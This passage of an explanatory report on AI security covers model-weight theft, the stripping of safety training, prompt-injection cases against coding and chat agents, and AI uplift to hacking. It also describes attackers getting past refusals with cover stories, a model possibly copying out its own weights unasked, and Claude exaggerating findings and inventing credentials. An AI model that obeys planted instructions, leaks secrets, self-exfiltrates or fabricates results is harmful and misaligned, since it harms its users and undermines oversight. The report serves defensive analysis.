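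The theft would probably be harder than these figures suggest. The network that Just Security describes had 20,000 accounts, and with that many, each of these times would be ten times as long. Compressing the weights by a factor of 32 also goes beyond the level at which the smaller test model kept nearly all of its ability. And the calculation assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however much data the thief moves, which Brown and colleagues list as a limitation. Their general point still holds, because a smaller file shortens the theft whatever the other numbers are.

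A company could try to thwart a thief who steals the weights gradually by regularly rearranging them, so that pieces taken in different weeks don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found an easy way to undo this for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model that way proved much harder.

Finally, a limit only covers the connections it applies to. A company may keep copies of its weights in several data centres, with a cloud provider and on its researchers' machines. A thief can steal the least guarded copy or take a part from each. Some insiders can avoid the network altogether, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte.

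### What the thief gains, and what is still missing

Someone who copies a model's weights doesn't get the company's filters, which usually run as separate programs on its own servers. The copy does include the model's trained refusals, because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, many safeguards are part of the weights. Removing these refusals takes little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing power, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. Those experiments are a few years old, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove.

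Removing a model's refusals can only unlock abilities it already has. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025, it retrained them for harmful uses and reported that they still fell short of its thresholds for high capability. Bengio and colleagues report that leaving harmful material out of the training data can make a model ten times more resistant to this kind of retraining than defences added later. This protects less well against hacking, because it would be hard to build a model that is excellent at finding and fixing bugs without also teaching it how to exploit them.

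A thief can also use the stolen copy to attack the company's other products. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Someone with the exact weights could test jailbreaks where the company can't see the failed attempts, then use the successful ones against the public service.

The thief still needs hardware. Running one copy of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes at least thirteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal group could rent those. Running thousands of agents at once, or training the next model, takes far more chips, and few groups other than governments and large companies can get that many. The thief also needs engineers who can work out the model's architecture and write the software to run it. If the thief compressed the weights heavily, the engineers also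 have to repair them. Without the company's training methods, the thief can't easily keep up when the company trains a better model.

Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. On that estimate, a government that stole a closed model that is already on sale would gain less than a year over what it could get for free. Gekker and colleagues warn that theft could erase years of a country's technological lead, which looks too high for such a model.

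### Why unreleased models raise the stakes

The warning makes more sense for unreleased models. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. The gap has been shorter for some later models, but they expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too. Internal models would then be further ahead of public ones, so stealing one would be worth more.

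Other people would also be less prepared if a model were stolen before its release. If someone had stolen Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, while Anthropic was still using it only internally, the thief could have used it to look for software vulnerabilities before the organisations that later received access could do the same. The thief might not have had to remove the model's refusals, because companies keep "helpful-only" versions without them for testing.

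An unreleased model is easier to protect in one respect: only staff use it, so the company can in principle set a much lower limit on outgoing data than it could for a public service. Delaney and colleagues worry less about outsiders than about insiders, who can access the weights and also use the model to do more damage. They also consider the possibility that a model with access to its own weights might copy them out without being asked.

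People who use a public model every day might recognise a stolen copy from the way it writes, but they could not recognise a copy of a model they had never seen. The company would also have to reveal that such a model existed before it could report the theft.

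## How do AI products give intruders new ways in?

The intruders described so far mostly used old methods, but AI products add a new one. With a prompt injection, an attacker can get a company's own AI agent to fetch a secret key and hand it over.

### Why prompt injection works

When an AI agent summarises a web page, its language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritise their instructions over anything on the page, but training makes this more likely without guaranteeing it. A sentence on the page can still steer the model, because the model processes it in the same way as every other sentence.

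Programmers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s in SQL, the language that many websites use to query databases. A visitor could type a database command into a search box, and a carelessly written site would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the site's command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix. A database handles commands and data differently, but a model only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be completely preventable.

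Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users themselves misuse the model. In a prompt injection, an outsider uses the model against its user, so a company is at risk even if none of its staff would ever misuse a chatbot. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection.

### A planted comment

Suppose a company publishes a program and has a coding agent answer bug reports from the public. The agent can read the code, run it and post replies. It also has a key to the company's cloud storage, because an engineer left the key in the agent's settings after a test.

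A stranger correctly reports that the program crashes on long file names. Below the report, the stranger adds a note asking any automated assistant to list its settings in the reply so that others can reproduce the crash. The agent confirms the crash, writes a helpful answer and pastes in its settings, including the key. The stranger copies the key from the public page.

The company allowed each of these steps. It let strangers post reports and let the agent read its own settings and reply in public, so a security program looking for forbidden actions would have found none.

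The theft was possible because the agent read untrusted text, had access to something valuable, and had a way to send it out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The company could have prevented the theft by removing any one of the three, for instance by having a person approve each reply. But many useful agents need all three. An email assistant, for example, reads messages from strangers, searches a private mailbox and sends replies. An attacker who wants to do damage rather than steal doesn't need a way to send data out if the agent can, for example, delete files.

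### Planted text on GitHub

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and discuss code, lets anyone with an account report a problem in a public project or propose a change to it. Many projects now have AI agents read these messages. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University showed that an attacker could steal credentials by planting instructions in messages read by agents from three companies. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, an attacker could make Anthropic's agent publish credentials as though they were a security finding. For GitHub's Copilot, Guan hid the instructions in a part of the message that the site doesn't display, though a person still had to assign the message to Copilot.

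All three companies confirmed the findings, but their fixes were partial. Anthropic blocked one of the tools its agent had used in the attack. Google added warnings to its agent's instructions, and GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its design. Guan objects that the agents still handle text from strangers in the same place as powerful tools and secret keys. This objection is strongest against Google's fix, because a warning is just more text for the same model to process.

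The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid a $100 reward. None of the three companies published a warning or gave the flaws CVE numbers, which identify flaws in the public catalogue that security scanners check. People running older versions therefore had no easy way to learn that they were exposed. Neither account describes a criminal using these flaws.

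In August 2026 the security company Novee presented more flaws of this kind, in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. It had found them in the companies' own GitHub projects, running on default settings. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that this time Anthropic issued a CVE number and several patches. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score and changed what its agent trusts when it runs without a person present. OpenAI separated the stages of its automated work, because instructions planted at one stage had carried over to the next. Novee mainly blamed the software around the models, which controls what tools an agent may use. That is fairly good news, because ordinary engineering can fix such software even if nobody can make the model reliable.

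#### The attack on Cline

Someone used a planted message against Cline, a free AI coding tool. Cline's maintainers had set up a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, and had given it far more access than it needed. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a report's title could make the agent run commands. Those commands could let an attacker tamper with stored files that a more privileged job later used to publish new versions of Cline, and so steal the publishing key.

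Khan got no response from Cline, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), and published the flaw on 9 February 2026. On 17 February an unknown person used a stolen publishing key to release a tampered version of Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the break-in to a GitHub report with a prompt injection in its title. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also concludes that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had published.

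The tampered version stayed up for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026). It only installed OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that is not malicious, and didn't start it. Cline cancelled the key, released a clean version and changed how it publishes updates. The damage was small because of what the attacker chose to install, but someone with the same key could have sent out code that stole developers' passwords.

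### Planted text and forged agents in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can connect it to their email, files and work chat. Zvika Babo of the security company Radware found that an email could contain instructions that ChatGPT followed when the user later asked for help with the inbox. Earlier attacks had sent data out by making ChatGPT add it to web addresses, which OpenAI had since blocked. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way to send data out without altering any addresses. Babo could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, so that the leak continued in later chats.

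Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. An AI-generated entry in an OECD database, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, states that thieves had taken data by then. Radware's report describes only demonstrations, so the entry is probably wrong. Willison (2026) describes a similar leak from Claude in July 2026, which revealed a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it already knew of the problem, fixed it by limiting which links Claude could follow.

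The AgentForger flaw affected workspace agents, which OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes as shared agents that can run in the cloud on a schedule and use connected apps. A user builds one by describing it in ordinary language. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found that a link to the building page could include this description, and that the page acted on it as soon as it opened. One click on a genuine ChatGPT link could create an agent that worked for the attacker, using the victim's email and chat. The attack required the victim to be logged in, have access to workspace agents and have connected at least one service.

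Web developers have long known this type of flaw as cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes the victim's browser do something the victim never asked for on a site where they are logged in. Ordinary web protections could have stopped it. The second mistake, more specific to AI products, was that the description that created the agent could also switch off the rule that a person must approve sensitive actions, such as sending email. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June 2026, four days after Zenity Labs reported it. Zenity Labs demonstrated the attack but did not report any real victims.

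### An old mistake in Codex

Programmers often keep several named versions of a project, called branches. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, set up a task, it passed the branch name to a command line without checking that it was only a name. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust showed that an attacker could hide a command in the name, have Codex's systems run it, and steal the token Codex used to log in to GitHub.

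The command line ran the text as it would have in any other program with the same mistake, which programmers call command injection. Nobody had to trick the model. Unlike prompt injection, this kind of flaw can be fixed completely, and the long-established fix is to check the input and mark it so that the command line treats it as plain text. OpenAI did both and put tighter controls on the tokens, according to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*.

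BeyondTrust told OpenAI about the flaw in December 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by 5 February 2026, according to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Patches ChatGPT DNS Data Exfiltration Flaw and Codex Command Injection*. BeyondTrust made the flaw public on 30 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a real theft. The tokens expired quickly, which would have hindered a slow attacker, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* explains that the researchers automated the attack, and a program can steal and use a token before it expires.

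### Why one stolen account now costs more

A coding agent is most useful when it can search all of a company's code, read the discussion about it and make changes. Its owner may therefore connect it to GitHub, email and work chat, and leave the connections in place for months. Someone who steals the owner's login to the agent gets access to all of these services without breaking into each one. In July 2026, for example, three researchers used an OpenAI employee's Codex account to reach the company's internal code.

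Plumb (2026) points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that many companies make this worse by keeping the code for many projects in one repository. GitHub can limit who changes each part of a repository, but anyone who can read part of it can read all of it. A thief can also use the agent to search for valuable files in minutes, instead of slowly exploring an unfamiliar network.

Criminals already steal logins to these agents. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that codexui-android, a working add-on for Codex with more than 29,000 downloads a week, had been sending its users' Codex login tokens to an attacker for a month. The malicious code was only in the version people installed, so a developer who read the code on the add-on's GitHub page would have found nothing wrong.

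Intruders can also use an AI agent that is already on the victim's computer. In August 2025, attackers put malicious code into Nx, a popular tool for building software. The code looked for installed AI coding tools, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and instructed them to search the computer for files that might contain secrets. The attackers didn't need to steal a login to an AI service, because the victims were already logged in.

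### Defences

Training has made models much harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by planting text in emails, web pages and code. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

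Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates may overstate the danger of a single attempt, because contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess. But real attackers can try many times. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing.

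Newer models resist prompt injections better. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections, so that it could train its other models to resist them. In a copy of the competition, GPT-Red beat the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on only 0.05% of those that OpenAI classes as direct injections, but a different attacker might find new ones that work. GPT-Red also got a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

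Filters that look for malicious text have a similar weakness. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always reword them. Willison is suspicious of products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The Next Web cites a review of 78 studies in which attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

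The more dependable protections limit what an agent can do after someone has fooled it. David C recommends that when an agent reads text from someone, its access should drop to what that person would be allowed. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the company's files. Companies can also give each agent its own account, with keys that expire quickly and open only what the task requires. They can watch for failed actions too, because an attacker usually needs several attempts to get an injection right.

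Such limits make agents less useful, which is probably why so many companies run agents without them. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users an optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts the tools that could send data out, so users lose some features. Willison notes that users who combine tools from several makers have to manage the risk themselves, because no maker controls the whole combination. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

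## How much does AI add to what an attacker can do?

AI can now do most of the technical work of an intrusion, and an attacker with little skill has used it to break into at least 14 companies. It is much less clear how many break-ins would not have happened without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and spies the company caught using Claude, tries to measure this uplift, but no one can observe the same attacker attempting the same break-in both with and without AI.

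### From the first scan to the ransom demand

The criminals in the invented example, who got into an AI company through its experiment tracker, had to find the tracker first. Searching for a way in is tedious and easy to automate. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left inside by mistake. The search used ordinary software. An AI agent probably saves such a criminal the most effort by helping to build the system, keep it running and work out what each key opens.

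AI also helps attackers get into a system in the first place. A Russian espionage group used it to register web addresses, set up servers, send fraudulent emails and watch for people who fell for them. The group's members stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. When attackers get in through a software flaw, AI can write the exploit, a task that used to require a specialist.

Once inside, human intruders spend a lot of time learning how an unfamiliar network fits together. Anthropic describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. These criminals often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave an AI agent a stolen key and a general goal, and the agent explored the network and wrote whatever scripts it needed. In one case they went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about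 three hours, while the invented criminals spent weeks on the same steps.

Staying hidden also takes less work now. When security companies learn to recognise a piece of malware, its owners normally have to rebuild it by hand. The Russian group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it.

When the files are large, AI adds least to exfiltration, because it can't speed up the victim's connection. It is more useful for choosing what to take and sorting it afterwards. The Russian group used AI to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, which would otherwise have needed many analysts.

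Anthropic argues that help at every stage matters more than AI-written exploits alone, and simple arithmetic supports this. If an intrusion has five steps and each works half the time, the whole intrusion works about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises each step's chance of success to 80%, the whole intrusion works about 33% of the time, or ten times as often. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the gain would be smaller in practice, but modest help with all five steps can still matter more than an excellent exploit for one of them.

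### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Many software flaws only make a program crash, and it takes skill to turn a crash into control of the computer. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can do this on 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system.

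For each flaw, the agent receives a description, the program's source code and an input that triggers the flaw. It then has two hours to capture a "flag", a secret value that it can read only by running code with rights it shouldn't have. AI judges check whether the agent used the flaw it was given or got in some other way.

| Model | Flags captured | Using the intended flaw | Still worked with standard defences on |
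|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues count only exploits of the intended flaw as successes, which makes the models easier to compare, but an attacker would accept any of the 226 flags. Agents that turned to a different flaw had usually found an easier one nearby, though a few dismissed the intended flaw as useless and searched for new ones.

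For the main test, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences, such as placing a program's data at random in memory so that an attacker can't predict where it is. When they reran the successful attacks with these defences on, most failed. The scores in the second column therefore overstate how often the same attacks would work on a well-configured computer. But each agent had only one attempt, and when Mythos Preview had six hours instead of two, it was still producing new exploits well after the second hour.

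GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, including failures, or about $260 per success. The figure for Mythos Preview's successes is slightly less certain than the others because Anthropic ran that test and used only Claude to judge the results. In a check of 58 results against human experts, Claude twice credited an agent with using the intended flaw when it had used a different one.

Scores have risen since. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on the same test amount to 17.5%, but the gap is approximate because OpenAI may have used a different time limit or setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score for the model on another test, ExploitBench, so that test can't measure further improvement.

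#### Racing the fix

Attackers often don't need a zero-day. When a software maker releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't installed the fix. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model built eight working exploits without help. Anthropic reports that the model also worked on 21 fixes for the core of Windows, for which Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, and produced eight chains of exploits that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

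Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 such vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports much shorter times from the security company Rapid7. The two companies studied different vulnerabilities, and attackers can speed up for reasons other than AI, so the figures don't measure how much AI adds to what attackers can do. They do suggest that the invented AI company took a bigger risk by leaving a fix uninstalled for three weeks than it would have in 2020.

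#### The browser inside Discord

The chat program Discord comes with its own copy of Chromium, the open-source software on which Chrome is based. In April 2026 that copy was nine major versions out of date. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) describes how Mohan Pedhapati, the security company's chief technology officer, used Claude to build a chain of exploits against that outdated copy. The work took a week and $2,283 in model use. The finished exploit opened the computer's calculator, which is the usual harmless way to show that an attacker could have run any program.

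Pedhapati also spent about 20 hours getting Claude out of dead ends. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* values that time at $200 an hour, bringing the total cost to about $6,283, and notes that Google pays $10,000 for exploits through one of its programmes. His time therefore made up nearly two-thirds of the cost. A beginner with the same budget would probably have stayed stuck, because recognising a dead end in browser security takes years of practice.

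Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a similar experience with an attack on Chrome. The researchers tried to supply most of the ideas and direction themselves, and checked the results, while AI did the repetitive work. But by mid-July 2026 Hacktron had given three models the public fixes for Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to ThreatCluster's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Constructs Chrome Exploit Chain* (2026), one of the models built a working exploit for Chrome 149, eleven versions newer than Discord's copy.

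AI also finds flaws that nobody has described to it. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports on flaws in internet-connected devices. But when the consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine leading models on a real, unseen flaw in a large software library, all nine scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The same models did very well on planted flaws. One flaw is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that tests with planted flaws may overstate what models can do.

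### Breaking into a whole network

An exploit may get an attacker onto one machine, but the files they want are usually on another. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, uses simulated company networks called "cyber ranges" to measure how well models can carry out the rest of an attack. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from initial exploration to full compromise. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

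A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a test network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks were small and undefended, and AI Security Institute staff gave the model its initial access. Critics could reasonably object that real companies defend their networks.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of those models solved it in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

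| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An amateur on RAND's scale has a budget of up to $1,000, enough for about six median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

An amateur couldn't get this result just by paying for access to the model, because the institute switched off the model's safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The missing security team is probably the biggest difference from a real attack. Fifteen hours is long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder, though five hours overnight might not be.

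Tests on real products support the same conclusion, with lower scores. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

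The AI Security Institute also tracks how long a task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Epoch AI, an independent research group, concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Sceptics had suspected Anthropic of exaggerating its abilities, but Epoch AI traced some of the doubts to tests of an earlier version and to benchmarks too easy to separate the best models.

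### A thousand cheap attempts

Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on each try. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the probability that a thousand tries all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once. After 3,000 tries, the chance is about 95%.

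A person who spends an hour on each try needs about half a working year to make a thousand tries. Agents can make them at the same time, so the limit is money rather than time. At 50 cents each, a thousand tries cost $500, which is less than almost any stolen customer database is worth. At GPT-5.5's $34.55 each, they cost about $35,000, so the attacker would want to choose victims more carefully.

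But the attempts often aren't independent. Suppose an attack works only on companies that haven't installed a particular fix, and one company in a thousand hasn't. An attacker who tries a thousand companies at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one that is exposed. An attacker who tries the same company a thousand times still has only a 0.1% chance, because repeating the attack doesn't change whether that company has the fix. More attempts therefore help a criminal who will rob any company far more than a spy who wants one particular company's model weights.

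Results on a single target can depend strongly on the attacker's ability. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never got in and GPT-6.2 Astra always did, so running the weaker model again would probably have wasted money. Trying again would have helped on The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. An attacker can also switch models. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 solved 26 tasks that no other model solved, even though Mythos Preview did better overall.

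Companies that use the same software can also be breached by the same method. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then revealed the vendor's keys. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with small variations on one method. A mistake shared by all the companies could have let all thirty attacks succeed, and fixing it everywhere would have stopped them. The criminal hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed.

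Defenders can also lower the attacker's odds, because each failed attempt can leave traces. A company can block the attacker after the tenth attempt, and an AI provider can close the account used to run the agents. An attacker who tries each of a thousand companies once is harder to block, since each company sees only one attempt.

### Attacks on real companies

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic believes works for the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the group persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on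 its own.

People chose the targets and built the system that ran Claude. According to a timetable from the report, reproduced by the security blog mbgsec (2025), Claude worked for one to four hours, scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. At ten minutes each, one person could review 48 targets in an eight-hour day.

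The blog described the scanning as unimpressive, because Claude seemed to be running existing free tools, but called the automatic exploit-building both "cool" and "scary". Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as credentials that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results. The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work. If human time was the only limit, the same staff could have handled five to ten times as many targets, but they didn't necessarily break into that many more.

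#### The attacker who left the logs behind

Better evidence about unskilled attackers comes from the files of a careless attacker who broke into a server and ran Claude Code and Codex on it. The server's owner noticed, copied the files and gave them to the security researchers at OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the attacker's instructions and the models' reasoning. The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies.

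The attacker often typed instructions as vague as "recon this". Claude did nearly all the rest: it researched the services a company had exposed to the internet, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, checked that they worked and collected data. Even the copy of Claude was stolen, from a software developer whose server had been compromised in February 2026.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more signs of inexperience. The attacker asked Claude to improve a CV that gave their full name, location and education. They also asked how much the stolen data was worth, and Claude ranked the victims by likely ransom in a report titled "Goldmine". Nothing in the logs shows that the attacker made any money. Finding a buyer or frightening a company into paying may still require skills that the attacker lacked.

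#### People who already had skills

Anthropic's 2026 report claims that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals. Several of its examples fall short of that. A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates had agents search security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one of their systems produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The team already had some experience, since one of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

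A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, against at least four sites. Elsewhere, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Claude seems to have meaningfully increased what one person could do, but the activist also built a custom scanner, which suggests they already had some skill. Skilled outsiders have also used AI against AI companies, including the three researchers who got into OpenAI in July 2026.

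Google has reported a criminal case that didn't involve Claude. According to the technology blog Virtual Uncle, Google had "high confidence" that criminals used an AI model to find a zero-day that got past two-factor login checks and to build an exploit for it. They planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google's researchers caught them first.

### How often safeguards got in the way

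Across the 1,000 or so sessions that OALABS studied, each of which could contain many requests, Claude's safeguards blocked the attacker nine times and Codex's once. The attacker usually claimed to be carrying out an authorised security test, and after a block they tried again with milder wording. Most of the blocks came after the data had been stolen, when the attacker asked how to make money from it.

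When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the agent before it took any action in 88.2% of tasks, and the agent made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The researchers used their ordinary prompt, without a cover story. The OALABS attacker used a cover story and older models (Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex), so the two results don't conflict.

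Newer models have tighter limits. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra for defensive work such as reviewing code and blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central. Anthropic found no one using its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for hacking between December 2025 and August 2026, though it can report only the misuse it detects.

Cover stories remain a problem because the same claims are often true. Professional testers break into companies with permission, and they give a model the same instructions as a criminal would. OALABS doubts that even people can reliably tell the two apart by reading a conversation, and its own researchers triggered Claude's safeguards while writing a tool to analyse the logs. Stricter refusals would also push some attackers towards open-weight models, which are less capable than the best closed models but don't report their users.

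### Why the size of the uplift is still uncertain

Most of the evidence about real attacks comes from companies describing the misuse of their own products. Anthropic says that it picked notable cases for its 2026 report and that they aren't typical. A frightening story about Claude makes the company look careless but also advertises how capable Claude is, so it is hard to say whether its reports overstate or understate what AI adds. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so it may never know if an attacker did the difficult part by hand or with another model.

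Anthropic has published broader figures from 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised AI to run an operation rather than for their technical skill. However, these figures cover attempts and give little indication of how many succeeded.

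Failed attacks are harder to see than successful ones, so published cases make AI look more reliable than it is. If someone asks an agent to rob a bank and it fails, there is no victim to report it. Some successful attacks also go unnoticed, especially those by intelligence agencies, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows how many attacks of either kind are missing from the published cases.

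The capability tests avoid these problems, because researchers count every attempt. But ExploitGym and Zero Energy measure what a model does alone. A professional team might have broken into Zero Energy without AI, in which case the model saved the team time and wages. For a beginner, the same model could turn an impossible attack into one that costs $168, if the beginner could get past the model's safeguards.

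To measure directly how much AI adds, researchers could recruit people of similar skill, give half of them an AI agent and have them all attack the same simulated network. Few published studies compare attackers in this way. The OALABS logs are detailed but don't allow this comparison, because they record only what the attacker did with an agent. Without one, this person might not have broken into any of the 14 companies, or might have broken into three or four using the free hacking tools that beginners have used for decades.

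## How did three researchers use an AI model to get into OpenAI?

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron took control of OpenAI's public help forum, used it to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts, and reached the company's internal code from there. Claude wrote the exploit for the forum. Claude Opus 4.8 could not get past the forum's defences, but Claude Opus 5 could when the researchers tried it about a day later. Nobody tried the same attack without AI, so the case doesn't directly measure how much AI helped, but it is unusual because the same people tried two models against the same real target.

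The three researchers were Harsh Jaiswal, Rahul Maini and Mohan Pedhapati, who had used Claude to attack Discord's outdated browser in April. They published their account of the OpenAI break-in in September as *Hacking OpenAI* (2026).

### From a picture to the source code

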